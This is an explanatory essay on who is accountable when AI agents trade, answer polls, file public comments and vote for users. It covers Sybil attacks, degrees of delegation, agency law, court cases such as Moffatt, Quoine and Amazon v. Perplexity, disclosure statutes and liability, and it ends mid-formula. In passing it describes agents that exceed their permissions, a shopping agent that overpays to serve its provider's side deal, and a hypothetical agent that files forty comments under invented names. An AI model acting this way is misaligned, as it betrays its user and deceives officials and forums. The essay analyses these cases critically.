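# Holding People Accountable for AI Agents That Vote, Bet and Deliberate for Them

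## What changes when a person takes part through an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing a trade or filing a comment, rather than only producing text for a person to use. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the company that supplies the agent or its underlying model is its provider. People now send agents into many kinds of forum, meaning any market, poll, docket, ballot or discussion where participants have a say in or influence over the result. Outside finance, most of the rules of these forums were written when only humans could write a comment or answer a questionnaire, and they often leave it unclear who is responsible for what an agent does and how many people a group of agents represents.

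Nora Beck, an invented user, has given one agent access to her trading account, email and web browser. On Monday it buys 100 contracts on the outcome of her state's election for governor. On Tuesday it answers a pollster's questionnaire about housing. On Thursday it files a comment on her city's proposed rule for short-term rentals, and on Friday it votes her 120 shares at a company's annual meeting. Nora read the comment before it went out but saw none of the rest.

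### Four questions about one act

Suppose Monday's purchase was ten times larger than Nora intended. Nora, the provider, or the trader on the other side has to bear the loss. Who bears it is a question of attribution, which means treating an agent's act as the act of its principal, in law or under a forum's rules.

When the city receives a comment under the name Nora Beck, the clerk may want to know whether it came from an agent working for the Nora Beck who lives in the city. That requires identity binding, a checkable link between an agent and the particular person or organisation behind it. The pollster may not care what her name is, as long as she appears in the results only once, a property known as uniqueness.

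Taking part through an agent also raises the question of fidelity, which is how closely the agent's words and actions match what Nora would have said or done. What counts as a match depends on the forum. Nora may hope that one candidate wins but expect the other to, so a faithful agent would tell a pollster that she prefers the first and bet on the second. For company votes, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that would vote as a small investor votes, and later perhaps as she would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. An agent that met the second standard could still cast the opposite vote from the one Nora would have cast with the time and knowledge she actually had.

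An AI agent can also fail to act faithfully for its user because it serves someone else's interests. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $450 and $425 and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. The buyer asked for a price under $500 and got one, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

The security threat list in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes separate entries for an attacker who runs a swarm of agent identities, an owner who disclaims what an agent did, and an agent that exceeds its permissions or budget. It has no entry for an agent that stays within its permissions and runs on the right model but misstates its owner's opinion.

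Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, has rules that address three of the four questions. Everyone must complete an identity check before trading. According to Kalshi's help pages, each user may have only one account, and further applications are automatically rejected. For people who connect their own software to the exchange, version 1.1 of Kalshi's developer agreement makes the account holder responsible for all use of the account, "whether authorized or not". If Nora's agent trades this way, she is as responsible to Kalshi for 1,000 contracts as she would be for 100, although the agreement does not settle what she might recover from the agent's provider. None of these three rules covers whether the trade expressed her forecast.

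Other designs leave out the person's name on purpose. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a scheme in which each person can vouch for a limited number of programs, and a website's operator learns only that some person has vouched for each one. An operator who wanted to hold someone accountable for a false statement would therefore have no name to start from. The same work mentions Web Bot Auth, a standard under which automated programs sign their requests. The signature would let a city clerk confirm which software had sent a comment, but not on whose behalf.

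### Sybil attacks

Now suppose that Nora's agent has her views on housing exactly right but answers the poll from fifty accounts. The poll's result is wrong because it counts her accurate answers fifty times. This is a Sybil attack, an attempt to gain extra influence by posing as many participants. It works wherever a forum gives weight to each identity and nobody can tell which identities belong to the same participant.

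The name "Sybil attack" comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions he called extreme and unrealistic. He was writing about networks of computers that share work, but the argument applies anywhere accounts are counted.

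*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) defines Sybils so that their share of a forum's identities can be calculated. Let N be the set of identities that the forum's operator can see, and P the set of principals, the real parties behind them. A function π maps each identity to its one owner. An identity i is a Sybil if another identity j has the same owner, so that π(i) = π(j). The infiltration rate α is the number of Sybils divided by the number of identities. All fifty of Nora's accounts are Sybils under this definition, including the first one she opened. If 999 other people answer the poll once each, α is 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. That is also Nora's weight in the result, compared with 0.1% if each person were counted once.

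A person who wanted fifty accounts used to have to make up fifty plausible sets of answers and type them in. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an AI agent's capabilities can be copied at almost no cost, and that the methods for proving that someone is a unique human, such as biometric scans or records of who knows whom, do not work for software. The number of agents is therefore poor evidence of how many people are behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. One proposed remedy is to certify the person instead of the program with a personhood credential, which digitally proves that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential, without revealing who they are.

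### What a forum counts

The harm fifty Noras can do depends on what the forum counts. The table includes DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which are groups that decide by votes recorded on a blockchain, usually weighted by how many tokens each member holds.

| Forum | What it counts | If Nora appears fifty times |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Money | The same money, split fifty ways |
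| Company or DAO vote | Shares or tokens | Her 120 shares still carry 120 votes |
| Poll | People | Nearly fifty times her proper weight |
| Rulemaking docket | Reasons, in principle | Nothing for repeating an argument, unless officials tally names |

A poll estimates how many people in a population hold a view, and anyone who answers twice distorts that estimate, so each person should answer only once. Elections and other votes by headcount need the same rule. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) explains that a system that gives out power per participant needs a way to stop one actor from easily appearing as several, and that voting systems usually require exactly one account for each participant. Such systems therefore have to check who each participant is, or at least that no one has more than one account.

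The rule would be a mistake in a company vote, where a holder of 12,000 shares is supposed to have a hundred times Nora's weight. The scheme that Fulay and colleagues propose for mutual funds also weights investors by how much they have invested. Investor i, who has put in sᵢ, gets the weight vᵢ = sᵢ / Σsⱼ, her share of all the money in the fund. If she divides sᵢ among fifty accounts, their weights still add up to vᵢ, so she gains nothing.

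The same holds for the money in a prediction market. Kalshi still limits each person to one account, which it says is to prevent manipulation. Extra accounts bring no extra money, but they could let a trader buy from herself to create the appearance of activity (a wash sale, which the developer agreement forbids). In a market, limiting each person to one account protects the honesty of the trading record rather than equality among traders.

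Rulemaking is the hard case because it is unclear how much the number of comments should count. US federal agencies must invite the public to send in "data, views, or arguments" on most proposed rules, and they must consider what is relevant in the replies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for commenters, *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, says that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters, but it also says that public support or opposition may help guide important policies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, expressly took no position on how much the number of comments on each side should matter in its recommendation on handling bulk comments, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021).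 City rules like the one in Nora's town vary, but the same ambiguity can arise wherever officials read comments for their arguments and also notice how many there are.

A reader who ignored the number of submissions would still face a different type of Sybil problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) focuses on protecting information, so it counts fifty agents' reports of the same observation as one piece of evidence. Comparing the texts will not always identify such repetition. Ten neighbours who each counted the rental flats on their own street might file almost the same sentence, even though each would be supplying separate evidence. Nora's agent could also write her single complaint about noise in fifty different styles without adding any evidence. The paper proves that the reports alone cannot always show whether they come from separate observations or repeat the same one.

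Names still matter in a docket, even if nobody is counting comments, because some comments are testimony. If a commenter writes that she lives next door to a rental flat, the value of her comment depends on whether she does. ACUS says that comments filed under the names of people who never sent them can deceive an agency most when the supposed writer claims to know the local situation.

### Four degrees of delegation

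Nora's agent does not need the same freedom for each of its four tasks. At the lowest degree of delegation, it drafts the comment on rentals, and Nora edits and files it. At the next, it advises her by reading the papers the company sends shareholders and recommending a vote against one director, and Nora casts the vote herself. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, urges boards to prepare for investors, from large asset managers to small shareholders, who use generative AI when making such decisions.

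Strictly speaking, software that only drafts or advises is not an AI agent, because a person still performs the act. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, makes the same distinction. It says that advice influences a decision, but a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something in the world.

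At the third degree, the agent acts within rules that the person has approved. The investing app Public introduced such a service for Kalshi's markets in September 2026. According to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the user describes a strategy and the app's chatbot turns it into a visual plan. Once the user approves it, the plan runs as fixed code that cannot trade outside the chosen conditions. This kind of arrangement does not require AI. Zaba and Liekefett (2025) describe a programme, cleared by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2025, in which small shareholders give a company a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends. Shareholders can override the instruction on any item or leave the programme at any time.

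Approving a rule is weaker than approving a specific act. If Nora has agreed that her agent will sell whenever the odds fall below 30%, and a false rumour pushes them to 29%, the agent sells. She authorised the sale, but she might well have stopped it if she had been watching.

At the fourth degree the agent acts at its own discretion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where agents debate on behalf of their users. At intervals the user sets, an agent can look through the open debates, pick those on which its stored notes about the user seem sufficient, and submit an opinion without asking the user. Users can correct the opinion afterwards, and fidelity at this degree depends on their checking it. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had ever revised one. The figure does not show whether the other 83 were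 content with what they read or never looked.

The four degrees simplify a finer scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, an observer who can only switch the agent off. (Scales differ in whose role they name: among those collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI on one and the user on another.) Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the model is able to do. A weak agent may run unattended while a very capable one has to ask before every step. Nora, her provider or the forum can therefore choose the degree of delegation, and can reasonably be asked to give reasons for the choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also warns of users who approve whatever appears on the screen, for whom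 the third degree differs from the fourth only by an extra click.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. Feng and colleagues start from the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Lawyers use the word for someone in a relationship with another person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes that relationship as one person's power to create legal relations between a principal and third parties, so a contract the agent signs binds the principal. The extent of that power depends on the agent's authority, which the principal may have granted outright or may only have led third parties to believe in.

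Both meanings of "agent" can appear in one market. Kalshi's rulebook defines an "Authorized Trader" as a natural person who is an employee or agent of a member, so the "AI agents" that Public offers its customers could not be Authorized Traders.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, the legal relationship also requires both parties to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Riedl and Desai stress that software cannot consent, and that the law cannot discipline it with fines or prison. In one of their examples, a human agent with permission to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 herself. Nora's software has no money of its own, so when it overspends, some person or company must bear the loss.

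*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Some legal scholars argue that if a principal uses a computer just as she would use a human agent, the law should treat the two the same way, while many others agree with the Restatement. On the Restatement's view, Nora's agent is an instrument, and a court would need a legal basis other than agency to hold her to its trade, comment or vote.

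## Court rulings on people and firms that act through software

If Nora had hired a human assistant for the week, lawyers could use settled rules to decide which of his acts counted as hers. Those rules do not apply directly to software, but judges and scholars keep borrowing from them. Without them, it is hard to see what Nora loses when her assistant is a program.

### How a human agent binds a principal

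Once Nora and her assistant, Sam, agree that he will act for her, he is her agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, even without a written contract.

Sam has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what Nora has said or done, that she wants him to do it. His authority includes the small steps the job requires, such as paying the exchange's fee. A careless instruction can therefore authorise more than Nora meant. If she writes "1,000 contracts" when she meant 100, and nothing about the order looks odd, Sam has authority to buy 1,000.

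Apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably believe. Suppose Nora tells a dealer that Sam handles her trading, then privately tells Sam to spend no more than $100. If he spends $500, the trade still binds her, because the dealer relied on what she had said and could not have known about the limit. The dealer's belief must come from something Nora said or did, so Sam's own assurance that he speaks for her is not enough.

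If Sam had neither kind of authority, Nora can still accept the trade afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do this in words or by her conduct, such as keeping the contracts after she learns how he bought them. The Restatement limits this power so that she cannot pick only the winners. She must accept the whole transaction, and she must decide before the election result is known. A ratification also does not bind her if she did not know the material facts.

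In return, Sam owes Nora a duty to be loyal, take reasonable care, follow her lawful instructions, stay within his actual authority and pass on information she would want. If he had a side deal with a seller, like the shopping agent that Riedl and Desai imagine, he would breach the duty of loyalty and might have to hand over what he gained. If he makes a contract in Nora's name without the power to do so, he is normally liable to the dealer for claiming authority he lacked. So if a trade goes wrong, the dealer can usually recover from either Nora or Sam.

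### Why a program counts as a tool

The Restatement comment that rules out programs as agents calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

This leaves Nora worse off than she would be with Sam. If Sam had placed the order, she could argue that he exceeded his authority and that she never led the exchange to think he was acting within it. She can't argue this about a tool, because a tool has no authority, and an order placed from her account with her password looks like hers. The tool also has no duty of loyalty to her, and to recover a loss she would have to claim against the provider, under their contract, which may exclude such claims, or under product liability law. Still, she is not liable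 for everything the tool does. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not automatically have to pay for the crash, and a court could likewise consider what Nora did and what she should have foreseen.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The word "agent" is misleading, because the official commentary calls the program a tool and treats its actions as the user's own. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts to adapt the definition.

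The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition leaves open Nora's main question, whether a purchase of 1,000 contracts she never wanted was legally hers.

UETA also lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. This helps a customer who types the wrong number into a shop's website. The rule does not mention mistakes made by the customer's own program.

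Only one of Nora's four tasks, the trade, is clearly a contract. Her poll answers and her comment to the city are statements, and her vote exercises rights she already has as a shareholder, so section 14 does little to settle whether they are hers.

### A firm's chatbot: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia, concerned a chatbot's statement about a fare. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 while looking for flights after his grandmother died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this.

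Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak even if an employee at a ticket desk had given the information, since a principal is generally liable for what an employee with apparent authority tells customers.

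The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page of its site that gave the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means causing a loss by carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and awarded $650.88 in damages. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, explains that this was the difference between the ordinary fare and the bereavement fare. It adds that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI, so the result does not seem to have depended on how the software worked.

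Decisions of this tribunal do not bind other courts, and *Moffatt* is useful mainly for its treatment of the "separate entity" argument. Its reasoning is harder to extend to the forums that Nora's agent uses. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and he could show exactly what the mistake had cost him. A pollster who received a wrong answer from Nora's agent would struggle to prove either a duty of care or a specific loss.

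### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v. B2C2*

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, but a program has no knowledge in the sense judges mean. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after two companies' trading software made a deal that no trader would have expected.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. Quoine's software normally supplied the exchange with offers based on prices elsewhere. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped it from doing so, and the list of offers almost emptied. B2C2's program then fell back on a price its programmer had set for times when it lacked market data, and offered to sell ether for ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's platform had calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for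 their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract may fail if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew it. Since both sides had traded through programs, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority considered the knowledge of the programmer who had decided in advance how B2C2's software would respond.

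WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the resulting test. A court considers whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. His knowledge counts from the time of programming until the contract is formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only his state of mind when he wrote the software. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price as a precaution, not to exploit a mistake, so the defence failed. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

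The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have considered how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so B2C2 should not have kept its windfall.

The majority's test does not suit Nora's agent well. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and nobody writes its prices down in advance. If it buys contracts at a price that only a mistaken seller would offer, there may be no person with the relevant knowledge, because the provider's engineers will never have thought about her state's election and Nora may not have thought about the price. The longer period that the Court of Appeal adopted would cover a case where Nora notices her agent exploiting a broken price feed and lets it carry on, but it also gives her a reason not to monitor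 the agent. Mance's approach avoids this difficulty because it does not require the court to find anyone who knew about the mistake when the programs traded.

### When a site refuses the agent: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Air Canada and Quoine had both chosen to deal with the public through software. Amazon has tried to stop its customers from doing the same to it. Its opponent, the AI company Perplexity, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes how it works:

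1. The user tells the Assistant to do something on Amazon's site, such as find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers analyse the pictures and return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on her own computer carries them out, and only that browser communicates with Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies software to a website. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar California statute.

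Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts a precedent that helped Amazon. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. The district court followed similar reasoning in March 2026. It found that Perplexity probably had its users' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered the company to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case went on. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start.

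On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

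Because the judges concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, they did not have to decide whether a user's permission can override a site's refusal. They also said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable under other laws, such as tort. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), more autonomous agents, or agents whose providers contact a site's servers directly, could still create liability under the Act. This limit matters here because an agent that scans open debates overnight and submits opinions without its user is likely to run on the provider's machines, an arrangement the ruling does not cover.

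In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for the user if she is the one accessing the site. The court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which are a contract with its customers.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling had concerned only the temporary order, so the lawsuit continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the new complaint as resting on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that the company's own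 servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on which computer had contacted Amazon's, so it will be much less useful to Perplexity if Amazon can show that the Assistant works differently from the way the judges understood.

Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. Nora could therefore lose her account for breaking those conditions, even if she won the argument about hacking.

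### Whether an agent must identify itself

Part of Amazon's complaint about both companies is that their agents shop without identifying themselves as software. Agency law gives this complaint little support, because a human agent may generally make a contract without revealing that he has a principal, and the hidden principal can still enforce it. Amazon's situation is the reverse, since it knows whose account is being used but not that a program is using it. The August ruling did not require the Assistant to identify itself, although a site can require this in its terms.

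Bot disclosure statutes are narrower than their reputation suggests. California's law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law does not cover a comment on a city's rental rule, which is neither a sale nor an attempt to influence an election, and it usually will not cover an answer to a private survey.

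Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that fills in a web form may not be interacting directly with anyone, even if an official later reads the form. A separate rule covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It applies to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A lobbying firm that published unreviewed AI text could therefore have to disclose it, while a resident like Nora would not.

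Even full disclosure would have a limited effect, because the city cannot learn from a "written by AI" label whose opinion the comment contains or how many other comments the same person has sent.

### The case for and against a right to delegate

Perplexity has defended the Assistant as something close to an employee. Customer Experience Dive quotes the company as saying that Amazon does not believe in a person's right to hire labour or to have an assistant act for her. The argument is attractive because Nora could ask Sam to log in and order her groceries. Perplexity sees no reason for a shop to object when her software does a task that she or Sam could lawfully do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity on the narrower ground that users operate the tool, and welcomed the August decision as legally and technically correct.

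The comparison with an employee is hard to reconcile with the legal argument that won the appeal. Perplexity avoided responsibility under the CFAA because the Assistant is a tool, not a person, but a right to hire an assistant is a right to deal with a person, who has duties and can be sued.

Amazon argues that a business may decide which intermediaries it deals with. Its spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's choice about whether to take part. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture customers' login details, although Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see people's passwords. Some of Amazon's other objections are more commercial, such as its complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, though customers might regard that as a benefit.

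*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates the right to do something in an account from the choice of how to do it. It defines a "delegation right" as an account holder's power to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can revoke the delegation at any time, and the proxy acts under her identity and can do nothing she could not do herself. The right therefore does not protect an agent that opens forty-nine extra accounts.

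Zhang and Xu then model a bargain among a user, an agent's provider and a platform, each of which invests before knowing how the gains will be divided. If the platform has a free veto, it can wait until the others have built something useful and then threaten to block it unless they hand over much of the benefit. Users and providers who expect this, which economists call hold-up, invest too little. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, the threat disappears, but the provider has too little reason to spend money on safety, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and other people.

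The paper's preferred compromise is certification, which would protect access for any agent that meets a verifiable standard. The standard could require clear authorisation, records that others can audit and limits on the rate of requests. The platform could still refuse any other agent. In the model, though, platform control looks better where identity, privacy or harm to third parties matters most. Simulations under assumed values support the argument. They show how the incentives could work but do not measure how large the effects are in any real market.

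Polls and public debates test an assumption behind the delegation right, that how something is done can be separated from what is done. A grocery order is the same whoever places it, but a pollster wants Nora's own answer, and a deliberation may lose its purpose if she never hears the other side. Agency law has long recognised acts that a person must perform herself. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, a person cannot appoint an agent where public policy, or an agreement with someone else, requires personal performance. A citizen cannot send Sam to vote for governor on her behalf, though a shareholder may appoint a proxy for a company meeting. A forum that wants to exclude agents therefore has a better argument if it can explain why personal participation matters there. An interest like Amazon's in showing customers its own recommendations would be a weak argument.

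### Whether the user or the provider should pay

If software is treated as a tool, its user is the likely person to hold responsible, but many legal rules also require a certain state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires knowledge or recklessness. If Nora meant no harm and her agent cannot intend anything, a victim may have no claim.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to close this gap with objective standards. A court would compare what the AI did with what the law expects of a reasonable person in the same position, without asking what the AI intended. The people and companies that design and use the AI would be responsible for any shortfall. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. If Nora would have to pay for Sam's carelessness, she should be held to the same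 standard after giving his job to a program.

Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that agency law describes the problem better than it solves it. Nora knows less than her agent about what it is doing, has given it discretion, and cannot be sure that it is serving her. When the agent is human, the familiar remedies are to pay for good results, watch the agent's work and punish disloyalty. But bonuses and the threat of dismissal do not motivate software. Watching it closely removes much of the benefit of delegating, and an agent that acts faster than Nora can read will finish before she intervenes. It may also pass work to other agents she has never heard of. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements, including ways of making agents visible to outsiders and rules on liability for those who build them.

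Under both positions, people must be held responsible, but the pressure falls on different people. An objective standard is easy to apply to Nora if reasonable care means setting a spending limit or checking her account daily, but it is unfair if reasonable care means predicting the behaviour of a model she did not build and cannot inspect.

The main argument for moving some liability to providers is that a provider chooses the default settings, can require confirmation before a risky step, and can spot an error that affects thousands of users when each of them has seen it only once. It can also spread the cost of accidents through its prices. But the provider does not know what a user privately wants and cannot stop her from giving a reckless order, and a user who never had to pay would have less reason to be careful. Providers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may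 have no contact with the user. It seems sensible to divide liability by cause, so that the user pays for her own mistakes, such as typing an extra zero, and the provider pays for recurring faults in its software.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's software had unlawfully screened him out for many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its tools. The ruling did not decide whether discrimination had occurred, but it shows that a court can regard software as a tool and still treat the company that provides it as an agent with its own liability. It is uncertain whether this reasoning would apply to Nora's provider, because the judge was interpreting anti-discrimination statutes that mention employers'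 agents.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt*, as Rivers understood it, would fail. Defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. Nora and her provider could therefore each blame the other, but neither could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

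### Forty comments from one instruction

Suppose that this time, instead of drafting her comment on the rental rule, Nora tells her agent to "oppose this rule" and goes to work. By evening it has filed forty comments with the city, each in a different style.

If all forty comments carry Nora's name, her problem is embarrassing but probably not costly. If Sam had sent them, he could hardly have claimed to reasonably believe that she wanted forty, so he would have had actual authority for one comment and perhaps a follow-up. The clerk might reasonably take the first as hers because it came from her email address, but would have growing reason to doubt the rest. When Nora found the comments in her sent mail, she could adopt one and withdraw the others, since each filing is a separate act. If she read them all and did nothing, a court could treat her silence as ratification. Under the tool approach,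 all forty are hers from the start, without any of this analysis.

Suppose the agent signs the comments with forty invented names. As the user of the tool, Nora has in effect addressed the city under forty false identities without knowing it. Laws against deceiving officials usually require knowledge. The federal false-statements statute, for instance, punishes those who act "knowingly and willfully", and it would not normally cover a city docket. On Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would consider whether a careful person would have given such a vague order to a program with access to her email and browser, without setting a limit or checking the result. Nora may well have been careless, but the city would still need a legal claim, and negligence law seldom compensates for losses like a few hours of wasted staff time. AB 316 removes a defence but does not give the city a claim.

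The provider's position depends on facts that Nora cannot see. If the word "oppose" regularly sets off mass filings, the provider could have found the fault in testing and required the agent to ask before sending a second comment. If Nora had earlier told the agent to "do whatever it takes", she would bear more of the blame. If the forty names belonged to real residents, the comments would not be theirs under any of these doctrines, because they had neither used the tool nor led anyone to think it spoke for them.

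The simplest and most useful remedy may be for the city to treat all forty comments as a single submission from Nora and read them for whatever arguments they contain. The clerk can do that easily when every comment has her name on it, but when the names are invented, someone first has to discover that the comments share an author. Neither agency law nor the disclosure statutes give the clerk a way to find out.

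## Agents that bet: Public, Kalshi and Polymarket

A regulated exchange is better placed than a city clerk to discover that one person is behind forty acts, because it checks its customers' identities before they trade. It also has less reason to worry about whether an agent faithfully represents its user's beliefs, since anyone who pays the price may buy, whatever their views.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, uses the term "event contract" for a derivative that typically has two possible payoffs, depending on whether something happens. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and pays $1 if a certain candidate becomes governor of Nora's state and nothing if he loses. Nora pays $40 for 100 contracts. She receives $100 if he wins, a profit of $60, and loses her $40 if he doesn't. The traders on the other side put up the remaining $60, so all the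 money is in place before the vote.

The price is also a forecast. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment on how to regulate these markets, notes that prices reflect traders' combined beliefs about an event. A price of 40 cents therefore suggests a roughly 40% chance that the event will happen.

### How an agent chooses a bet

An agent looks for prices that differ from its own estimates. In *Turning Probability into Assets*, the crypto researcher 0xjacobzhao divides the work into four layers: collecting news and market data, estimating the probability of the event, deciding how much to stake, and placing the orders. If the agent puts the candidate's chances at 50% while the price is 40 cents, it expects to make 0.5 × $1 − $0.40 = $0.10 on each contract, before fees.

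One way to set the stake is the Kelly criterion, a formula that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money. If p is the agent's estimate and m is the market price, the agent should stake this fraction of its funds:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

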